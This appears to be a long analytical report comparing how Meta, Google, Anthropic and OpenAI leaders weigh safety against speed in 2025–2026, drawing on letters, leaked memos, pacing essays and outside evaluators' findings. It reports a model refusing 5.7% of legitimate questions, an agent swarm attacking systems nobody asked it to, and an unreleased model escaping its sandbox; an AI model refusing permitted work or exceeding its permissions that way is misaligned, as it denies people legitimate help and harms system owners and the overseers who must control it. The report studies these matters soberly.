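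A lab would release its weaker models and keep control of its stronger ones if it were cautious, but also if it wanted to charge for the stronger ones. One of Zuckerberg's reasons for openness in 2024 was that Meta wasn't in the business of selling access to its models. That reason had become much weaker by July 2026, when Meta was offering outside developers access to Muse Spark 1.1.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, updated in April 2026, covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. Meta's staff first test a model without safeguards and assign it a risk level. They then add safeguards and assess the remaining risk. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether to release the model. Meta promised to publish a report with every frontier release, open or closed.

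Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, dated 9 July 2026, found that without safeguards the model reached the "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons, and that Meta could not rule out the same level for cybersecurity. Meta trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added ways to detect and deter persistent misuse. It judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower" and released the model.

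The cybersecurity results are hard to reconcile with the letter. In one of Meta's tests, people seeking help with cyberattacks succeeded 2.8% of the time with Muse Spark 1.1, compared with 32% to 43% for three competing models. Muse Spark also refused 5.7% of legitimate questions in that test, while the other three refused at most 2.2%. A month later, Zuckerberg warned that restricting people's capabilities leads to centralisation, yet his company's model was the most restrictive of the four on this test. That should reassure people who worry about misuse, but it also suggests that the letter is a poor guide to how Meta's safety staff work.

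These safeguards depend on Meta running the model. Someone who downloads a model's weights can train the refusals away, and Meta can't monitor how the model is used after that. If Meta released the weights of a model as capable as Muse Spark 1.1, it would give up much of the protection that justified this release. So far, Meta's practice fits the guarded sentence in the 2025 letter better than the confident argument in the 2026 letter.

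### Acting alone and acting together

In September 2026, while other labs were calling for the industry to slow down, Zuckerberg (2026) posted on X that each lab could move at whatever pace safety required. He argued that people won't use agents that don't do what they ask, and that labs face heavy liability if their models cause harm. In *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) placed him closer to Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can".

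Those incentives are real, but they mostly apply to harms that customers notice or that courts can make a company pay for. The victims of a pandemic might never have used the product, and the damage could far exceed what any company is worth.

Zuckerberg also wrote that Meta had delayed Muse for "several months" to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to do the same. If safety and security were the main reason, the delay is the best evidence in Meta's favour, because he says even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". But he mentioned the delay only afterwards, when it helped his argument, and Meta may have had other reasons to wait, since it had recently rebuilt its AI division. The delay is also hard to reconcile with his warning that losing a month could endanger America's lead, unless he objects only to delays that governments impose.

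Zuckerberg supports some joint commitments. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that he was the main author of the accord that AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September. The one-page accord asks labs for four layers of safety controls, with no penalties and no timeline. He told reporters that the companies' boards would independently review the auditors' findings (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Read the deal*). He had suggested something similar for the whole industry in his August letter, so on this point the letter did predict what he would do.

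Meta did not sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November, although ten companies did, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. This is only weak evidence that Meta cares less about safety than the companies that signed, because Google and the American government did not sign either, and Meta had already accepted outside audits in the White House accord.

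## Internal memos that became public

Internal memos seem more revealing than public letters like Zuckerberg's, because a leader giving instructions often has to choose between aims that an essay can praise equally. Reporters obtained four important memos between February 2025 and March 2026, one by Google co-founder Sergey Brin, one by Altman, and two by Amodei.

### Brin on the "final race"

On the evening of 26 February 2025, Brin posted a note to staff working on Gemini, Google's family of AI models. The New York Times' *Google's Sergey Brin Asks Workers to Spend More Time In the Office* (2025) first reported the note. Brin wrote that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot" and that Google could win it if staff would "turbocharge" their efforts. He recommended coming to the office at least every weekday and called 60 hours a week "the sweet spot of productivity".

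Brin's note did not change Google's official policy, which still required only three days a week in the office. He wanted to change how people worked, and he put speed first. He expected AGI to arrive when AI began to improve itself, so he wanted the Gemini teams to become the world's most efficient coders by using Google's own AI. He described this kind of takeoff only as the way to win, whereas Altman had said in 2023 that it would be safer if it were slow.

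The Verge's *Google’s cofounder tells AI staff to stop ‘building nanny products’* printed Sergey Brin's whole note, which has nine headed points. The last is "No punting", where punting means that a chatbot avoids answering a question. Brin complained that Google's products were "overrun with filters and punts of various kinds" and that the company had to trust its users.

The New York Times and The Verge both reported that Brin wanted longer hours, but the Times left out that he also wanted fewer filters, which matters much more for judging how he ranked safety. The Verge interpreted this as a push to remove Gemini's guardrails. That may be too strong, because filters can block harmless questions as well as dangerous ones, and Brin did not say which he meant. But he did not ask anyone to check which filters were worth keeping, and his note did not mention safety work.

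Brin's note is fairly good evidence that he saw filters mainly as a nuisance. It is weaker evidence about Google, because Brin's only formal role was a board seat, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, did not write the note.

### Amodei on money from the Gulf

In a Slack message obtained by WIRED, Amodei told Anthropic's staff on 20 July 2025 that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He conceded that the investment would enrich "dictators" and said he was "not thrilled about it". But he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on, The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*.

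A year earlier, Anthropic had turned down Saudi money on national security grounds. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, gives the fullest account of why Amodei now thought differently:

- The Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and without some of it Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier".
- Competitors were already taking Gulf money. Amodei would have preferred that nobody did, but without a common position Anthropic was "stuck with it as an individual company".
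- The investment would be "purely financial" and narrow in scope, so that the investors would not gain leverage over the company.

Amodei also distinguished between money and hardware. Tangermann reports in *Leaked Slack Messages Show CEO of "Ethical AI" Startup Anthropic* that he thought it would be "dangerous" to put key AI hardware in the hands of authoritarian governments. He was happy to sell Claude in the region as long as Anthropic built no data centres there and enforced its usage rules.

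Amodei himself raised the best objection to the plan. He wrote that potential investors in the next round have "some soft power" even without a formal say, and he worried that the largest investments might be hard to get without further concessions.

The message does not flatly contradict "Machines of Loving Grace", in which Amodei wanted democracies to set the terms for powerful AI. His public argument was mostly about who controls chips and models, and a small shareholder would not control either. His complaint in the message about acting alone also resembles his later public argument against slowing down alone.

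In the essay, the democracies had to stay ahead, whereas in the message it was Anthropic. If Anthropic had refused the money and fallen behind, OpenAI and Google, both American, would still have been at the frontier. To justify the private decision with the public argument, Amodei also has to claim that it matters a great deal which American company leads, presumably because Anthropic would be more careful than the others. He may be right, but each of his competitors could make the same claim about itself.

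*Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that by early September Anthropic had named Qatar's sovereign wealth fund as a "significant" investor in a $13 billion round. MGX, an investment company launched by Abu Dhabi, co-led a $30 billion round in February 2026 and joined a $65 billion one in May. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on its stake at the end of Anthropic's first day of trading. Amodei had correctly predicted who would benefit. The deals were purchases of shares, which fits the limit he had set.

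The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) notes that MGX's chairman is Abu Dhabi's national security and intelligence chief, whom researchers and reporters have linked to the hacking of dissidents' phones. In May 2026, the month of the second MGX round, Anthropic published a policy paper that urged democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments but did not mention the investment. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that Abu Dhabi's stake made the company's stance look more like "a cynical policy position" than a sincere passion for democracy.

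Tokson's inference is reasonable but goes further than the evidence. Someone who cared a lot about authoritarian AI, and thought Anthropic's survival at the frontier would help prevent it, might have taken the money too. The Intercept itself thought MGX's stake was probably small and its influence limited. Leaving the trade-off out of the policy paper is harder to excuse, because Amodei told his staff about it plainly and the paper's readers would have found it just as relevant.

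### Altman's "code red"

Altman sent his memo on 1 December 2025, after rivals launched strong new models. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025) reported that he told staff it was "a critical time for ChatGPT". He also called for what Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) described as a "surge" to improve the chatbot.

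This memo contains the clearest choice of the four. Altman wanted ChatGPT to become faster, more reliable and more personal, and to answer more questions. To free up people for this, he delayed advertising, AI agents for shopping and other tasks, and a personal assistant called Pulse, according to Android Authority. Several of these projects were supposed to bring in revenue, and OpenAI had been relying on them to break even by 2030 (Fortune, 2025). Altman was therefore giving up some income, at least for a while, to keep ChatGPT ahead of its competitors.

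The passages that reporters quoted from the memo don't mention safety work, either as a priority or as something to postpone, so they don't show whether safety staff had to join the surge. The memo does show that Altman delayed the agents because he needed the staff elsewhere. Someone who saw only the delay might have taken it for caution, since agents that act on their own are riskier than a chatbot that only answers questions.

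Fortune (2025) reported that eight days after Altman sent the memo, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, discussed the push at a conference and promised "a really exciting series of things that we release". His public message was much the same as the memo's, but the memo also listed the delayed projects, and that list is the best evidence of what OpenAI valued less.

### Amodei on OpenAI's Pentagon agreement

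On Friday 27 February 2026, the Trump administration announced that it would remove Anthropic from all federal systems and had struck a deal with OpenAI. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms over concerns about domestic surveillance. Within hours, Amodei sent more than 2,000 employees a 1,600-word memo about it. The Information published the full text the following Wednesday.

In an internal memo, Amodei called Altman's public statements "straight up lies". He wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because it hadn't given Trump "dictator-style praise", according to The Information's *TITV Breaking News* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Slams Sam Altman For 'Straight-Up Lies' In Pentagon Deal* reports that he also argued OpenAI had mostly wanted to placate its employees, while Anthropic had wanted to prevent abuses. His own memo was also addressed to employees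 who needed reassurance.

This is the only one of the four memos in which safeguards were the main subject, but they were limits on what the military could do with AI and had little to do with keeping AI under control. The memo supported a decision that Anthropic had already made. That decision is much better evidence than the memo, because Anthropic lost its federal business by refusing the terms, while Amodei faced no consequences for criticising OpenAI to his own staff until somebody leaked what he wrote.

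One of Amodei's criticisms soon gained support. Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, reported on 3 March that OpenAI was adding an explicit ban on using its AI for domestic surveillance of Americans. Amodei's memo did not become public until the next day, so OpenAI was not responding to its publication. The change suggests that the original agreement had a gap where Amodei thought it did. It does not show that Altman had lied or that OpenAI cared mainly about placating its staff.

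Fortune (2026) reported that several people who had sympathised with Anthropic in the dispute criticised the memo, and that Amodei apologised for it that week. His considered view was probably somewhere between the memo and the apology. He wrote the memo on one of the worst days in the company's history, when most people would overstate their case. By the time he apologised, he was trying to reopen talks with the Pentagon and investors wanted the dispute to calm down, so he had good reason to understate his case.

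### Whether memos are franker than essays

| Memo | Decision it served | What came first | What gave way | Safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, February 2025 | No formal decision; longer hours and faster work | Winning the race to AGI | Filters and needless complexity | Not mentioned; filters treated as a fault |
| Amodei, July 2025 | Seeking investment from the Gulf | Anthropic's place at the frontier | Refusing to enrich dictators | None in the published extracts |
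| Altman, December 2025 | Moving staff to ChatGPT | A faster, more reliable ChatGPT | Advertising, agents and Pulse | None in the published extracts |
| Amodei, February 2026 | Defending the refusal of the Pentagon's terms | Preventing abuses | Federal business | Limits on military use |

Many people believe leaders tell their staff things they would not tell the public. The Intercept said Anthropic was "more candid" in its internal communications, and Amodei says much the same about himself. He credits constant communication without "corpo speak" for keeping the company's 3,500 employees aligned (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*).

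The fourth column of the table best supports this belief. Altman's and Amodei's long essays rarely name anything that their companies will give up, but each of these memos does. In the Gulf message, Amodei makes an admission that he probably would not have volunteered in an essay. Even so, no author had to choose between releasing a model on time and testing it for longer, though Brin's complaint about filters comes closest to that choice.

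These executives may also not have expected their memos to stay private. In the Gulf message, Amodei predicted that journalists would accuse him of hypocrisy, which he called a "Comms Headache", and part of the message reads like a reply to outsiders. Google publishes some staff messages itself, including those in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, where Pichai and Hassabis wrote to employees about Hassabis's new role. Altman's memo on the Pentagon deal circulated on social media within days of the agreement.

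At Anthropic, essays and memos are hard to separate. The Washington Post found that Amodei leads the company through essays, long Slack memos and twice-monthly talks, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). His memos may simply be essays for a smaller audience of employees, whom he particularly wants to retain.

Leaks are also a biased sample of what leaders write. At a staff meeting in February 2025, Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, announced that the company had fired more than 20 people for leaking. In remarks leaked to The Verge, he described three kinds of leakers: careless people, people who hope to make the company look good, and people with an agenda against it. Careless leakers might pass on almost anything, but the other two kinds choose what to leak for its effect, and reporters then select from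 what they receive.

Selective leaking could heavily bias the public record. Suppose a leader sends ten memos a year about beating a rival and ten about safety tests. If each rival memo has a 20% chance of leaking and each safety memo has a 2% chance, the public will see, on average, two rival memos every year and one safety memo every five years. Readers would think the leader was obsessed with competition, although he wrote about both equally often. Firing leakers also distorts comparisons between companies, since those that punish leaks most harshly may look better only because less gets out.

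Shortening a quotation can also change its meaning. The Decoder reported that Amodei called OpenAI's agreement "80% safety theater", which implies that he thought some of it was real. The Information's summary shortened this to "safety theater". Readers can at least check the extracts from both Brin's note and the Pentagon memo against a published text.

Even a complete and candid memo may be weak evidence about the company as a whole. A memo about a chatbot's speed may leave out safety because safety was not its subject. Suppose 90 of 100 leaders who put safety first would leave it out of such a memo, as would 95 of 100 who put speed first. Its absence would then raise the chance that the author puts speed first from 50% to only about 51%. Brin's note is more informative because he brought up filters himself. The "code red" memo, which was about making ChatGPT faster, has the same limitation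 as the example, and readers could not have predicted from it that Altman would also speak to his staff about slowing down in 2026.

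## Amodei's two essays on slowing development, autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, Amodei published two essays on pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. On 12 September he wrote that the whole industry should slow down. On 30 November he wrote that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to make it safer. None of the four memos was about a delay of that kind.

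### Two reasons to slow down

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for pacing, one of which is recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post, describes three stages of this process. At first, people design the experiments and AI helps. Later, AI does most of the work while people supervise, and Parekh thought the industry was at this stage. In the end, AI designs, trains and tests its own successor with nobody involved.

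The other reason was the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei thought an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Milder incidents had occurred at Anthropic and elsewhere, so he wanted every lab to act as if this one had happened to it.

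The two reasons reinforce each other. If Amodei is right, faster progress will make AI systems' bad behaviour more harmful, even if the behaviour itself gets no worse.

### Why not in 2023?

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking labs to pause. Amodei wrote that a pause had made little sense then, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He argued that models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thought researchers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if slowing down gave them even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability.

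Amodei is probably right that researchers could not have learned much about dangerous agents in 2023. But some safety work was already possible. Anthropic's founders had been looking inside language models since 2021, and in April 2025 he still thought a reliable way to scan them might be five to ten years away. An extra year would have helped that work. Anyone who follows his argument will also tend to slow down late, because researchers learn most about danger from models that are close to being dangerous.

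### From "untenable" to "must"

In January Amodei had called substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". Less than eight months later he wrote that "we must slow the pace". New evidence explains part of the change, since he had said in January that stronger evidence of danger could justify much stronger action. But his main objection then was that rivals and authoritarian countries would carry on regardless, and an alarming incident in America doesn't remove that problem. In September he tried to make it more manageable by dividing it into three steps:

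1. Each frontier lab admits embedded evaluators, outside safety reviewers with access similar to an employee's. They check that the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
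3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible, and take the difficulty of verifying compliance seriously.

Anthropic committed itself only to embedded evaluators. They do not slow development by themselves, but they make other promises easier to check, which matters because no lab will keep to a shared limit for long if it suspects the others are cheating. Every measure that would have slowed Anthropic required someone else's agreement. Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or America's lead, so he was giving up very little in September.

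Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* took the same position. It reported how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic expected these numbers to shift if labs coordinated on pacing.

### The race to the top

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains why Anthropic builds frontier models. Amodei believes that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so a careful company can reduce it, partly by getting others to copy its methods. He calls this a "race to the top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He wrote that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits tell them this.

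Amodei admitted "a real tension" in the strategy, because being ahead gives a company more influence over the others but also accelerates the field. He added in a footnote that a company that is behind can still influence others for the better, though less powerfully.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) defended Anthropic with illustrative odds. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly, but only a 60% chance when anyone else does, stopping alone looks like a bad bet. To extend the illustration, suppose Anthropic has a 40% chance of building it first. Staying in the race then raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60% to 68%. If the example Anthropic sets also raises the chance of a good outcome when a rival builds it first to 65%, the overall chance is 71%.

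But if Anthropic's presence also makes everyone hurry, and the hurry lowers every figure by 12 points, the total falls to 59% and the world would be slightly better off without the company. Nobody knows how large either effect is. Amodei's story about recruits is some evidence that rivals copy good practices, but it is hard to say how much Anthropic has sped them up.

### Five principles for a law

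Amodei's June proposal would have let the government block a model's release but not its training. In Part 2 he filled that gap. He outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier, with five principles that Parekh summarises:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, with the power to block training as well as release.
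- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- A model that reached a set level of capability could not go ahead without matching gains in safety and security.

*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei considered two ways to slow development. The government could limit the computing power that labs devote to AI research or block new models that lack adequate safeguards. He was open to both but preferred the second because it gives labs a reason to make safer technology. He suggested that a federal centre could decide when a pause was warranted.

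Amodei wanted this law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. He also argued that obeying it should not protect a company from being sued for negligence. If he had wanted regulation mainly to protect his own company, he would probably have asked for the opposite on both points.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic also took several steps without waiting for a law. It delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January, to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that it could last longer. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research on making later models more capable, though it can use the model for safety and security work during that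 time.

The company also paused general releases of new frontier models, delaying some launches, because its filters against misuse were not good enough. Johnson described the six weeks as a release delay, but Amodei's figure is for pretraining.

In September, Amodei had hoped to gain one or two years. Six weeks is about 12% of one year and 6% of two, so Anthropic would need almost nine such delays to gain even one year. But Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and a lab with a three-month lead would give up nearly half of that lead.

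If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, it makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. Stopping completely for six weeks would reduce that to about 1.8 years of progress at the earlier pace. The actual reduction would be smaller, because researchers can keep improving models that are already pretrained.

The 14-day wait will probably slow research very little for now. If, for illustration, the newest model made research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the previous one made it 1.8 times as fast, using the older model for 14 days would set research back by less than a day and a half. The wait would matter much more if AI could build its own successors within days. Even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would limit a lab to about 26 rounds of self-improvement a year, and a 90-day wait to four.

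In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports that Amodei suggested a legal wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own pause is therefore more a trial of the procedure than a serious limit on speed. Parekh notes that Amodei called the voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

The staff moves may be harder to reverse. Anthropic had already shifted dozens of technical staff from building models to alignment, security and related work, and it was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior people. The second group is about 3% of its 3,500 employees but presumably a much larger share of those who build models.

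Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. A delay that pleases shareholders is weaker evidence of a commitment to safety than one that angers them, because a leader who put speed first might accept it too. But Amodei could not have been sure the shares would rise, and the rise may have had other causes. Over the weekend there had been rumours, unconfirmed by Anthropic, that the company had found new ways to defeat encryption.

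### What the evaluators could see

Anthropic began keeping its September promise within five weeks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Six METR employees got company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff had already been working at Anthropic since 12 August, a month before the first essay, and that METR took no payment.

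METR's assessment, published on 5 November, found that Anthropic was moving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. When the same benchmark analysis includes other companies' models, the speed-up is only 1.4 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought that simply extending the trend put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, which would make a six-week delay very short.

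METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public saw little of the reasoning. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible for a company worried about a race, but it is also convenient. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR also did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

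Even so, the outsiders found a difference between what Anthropic said publicly and privately. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

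METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. By the end of November, Anthropic itself had said that it met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

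Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR was too small and too close to the company, and Anthropic could withdraw any authority it gave. METR itself says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The comparison with banking is too generous, since a bank cannot dismiss its regulators. But the November reports show that evaluators who can only publish may still correct a company's account of itself. Amodei's proposed law would address part of Gyges's objection by requiring companies to give evaluators access.

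### The November models and Kaplan's charts

Anthropic kept introducing models between the two essays, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. The September promise was only about evaluators, so this did not break it, but it shows how little the promise required the company to slow down.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, who had released similar data and proposed that labs use it to set common limits. These figures are useful for judging the pauses, but labs rarely share them. Publishing them was therefore a modest sacrifice and a step towards limits that others could check.

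机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, identifies three unreleased models on the charts, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. Anthropic was therefore holding back a better model than any it was selling. This supports Amodei's claim that caution has cost the company revenue, although every lab tests new models for a while before selling them.

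The charts also partly support the sceptics. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post had asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages anyway. A new internal model in November is consistent with that suspicion but doesn't confirm it. Someone else replied that a fake pause would be egregious and that an employee would probably expose it. The evaluators might also notice.

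Amodei put the risk of recursive self-improvement first. Keeping a model inside the company doesn't remove that risk, because a lab can use an unreleased model to build the next one. He wrote that Anthropic had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. That restriction is more relevant to this risk than a delayed launch is.

Kaplan thought loss was an excellent research tool but had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Labs could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that somebody could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, and its loss on ordinary text would understate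 its abilities. They thought a limit on loss would be good, but not as good as other pacing proposals.

Measuring computing power instead also has a drawback, because it can leave out advanced models. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A law that applied only above that figure would not have covered them. Amodei's June proposal used a computing threshold, so his later emphasis on capability thresholds looks like an improvement.

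### Whether careful operation is enough

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected to the assumption behind Amodei's whole plan, that good work and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. He called this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment and thought Amodei had asserted it without arguing for it. He accepted that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he considered even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If he is right, a race to the top brings every lab sooner to a standard that is still too low.

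Amodei replied that the risks depend on people's choices and that the right choices can make them "very small". He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That stopping condition is more definite than any in his earlier essays, but it would be very hard to meet, because a company could think safe AI was possible in principle and still be far from achieving it.

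Amodei and Mowshowitz mainly disagree about whether methods that work on current models will keep working on much stronger ones. Six more weeks of security and alignment work can help if the remaining problems are mostly in execution, but if researchers lack a basic idea, the project may fail even if it is well run. The incidents of 2026 don't settle the disagreement, since Amodei can blame them on poor training and Mowshowitz can point out that stronger systems will be harder to correct.

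### The problem of China

In Part 2 Amodei still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wanted to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips, and he welcomed a new hotline between the two governments for reporting incidents. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei disagreed that any slowdown would let China win, because he thought America had other ways to restrain China, including three bills on chips and related controls, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

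That answer works well for a six-week delay. Amodei put American models rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead. The answer works much less well for the extra year or two he hoped for, which would use up all of it. To gain that much time, he needs China to slow down as well, or chip controls to lengthen the lead. A third possibility is that Chinese labs depend partly on copying American models and would slow down when American labs did. One LessWrong commenter thought they were already falling behind because copying had become harder.

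Amodei's priorities are therefore close to those he held in January. The democracies' lead comes first, and safety gets whatever time that lead allows. He now wants to use more of the lead for safety, and Anthropic has started to use some of its own lead this way.

### How rivals and officials reacted

The first essay won support from competitors. Parekh lists Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella among those who agreed within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented. Washington then called it a hoax. But before the end of September the labs had signed the White House accord, promising to work with outside auditors or evaluators. This is some evidence that good practices spread, although government pressure differs from competition for recruits.

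In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked why anyone should trust AI companies to regulate themselves. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares. A slowdown that applied equally to every company would tend to preserve the leader's position. Government-enforced rules would address part of this objection, and Amodei asked for them in Part 2.

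*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails after Part 2. Constantin reports that Google DeepMind had sent a different signal one day earlier, when it credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had said in September that regulating AI would be a top priority for a Democratic majority, which his party won in November.

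### The six questions, September and November

| Question | "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 2026) | Part 2 (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Which risk? | Recursive self-improvement; misaligned swarms of agents | The same loss of control, plus cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| What order or condition? | Slow down if others do, and keep America's lead | Stay ahead of autocracies; match new capabilities with safety |
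| What would make him stop? | He asks for slower progress, not a halt | Coming to believe that safe AI is impossible |
| What cost? | Outside reviewers inside the company | At least six weeks of pretraining; some launches; more than 100 staff |
| Who can check, and when? | Embedded evaluators, starting "now" | METR and others; next decision on pretraining in January |
| What was the company selling? | Claude models, with a stock market listing on the way | Claude models, and shares that had been trading for 11 days |

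Amodei's answer changed most on what his own company would give up. In September he asked others to accept limits, and by November his company had accepted some small ones. The January decision will be informative if security and alignment work is unfinished by then, because a leader who puts speed first would find it much harder to extend the delay while a rival launched a stronger model than to accept the first six weeks.

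## OpenAI's statements on slowing down, August to November 2026

On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei published the second of those essays, OpenAI published its own call for limits on superintelligence. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, signed it. By then, OpenAI's leaders had spent almost four months talking to reporters, researchers, staff and rivals about slowing down. They consistently said that safety should set the pace, but in August they described what OpenAI itself had paused, and by the end of November they were mostly proposing rules for every lab.

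### The August slowdown

In mid-August, Altman told TIME's Alex Heath, "I think it is a good time to slow down." He attributed the decision to research observations of "various degrees of misalignment", according to Techmeme's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's decision to pace its AI development was caused*. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off environment where researchers run it.

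OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, describes a limited, two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the models the company was preparing for release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while researchers studied smaller ones. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the top risk level in its safety policy, "Critical", for cybersecurity.

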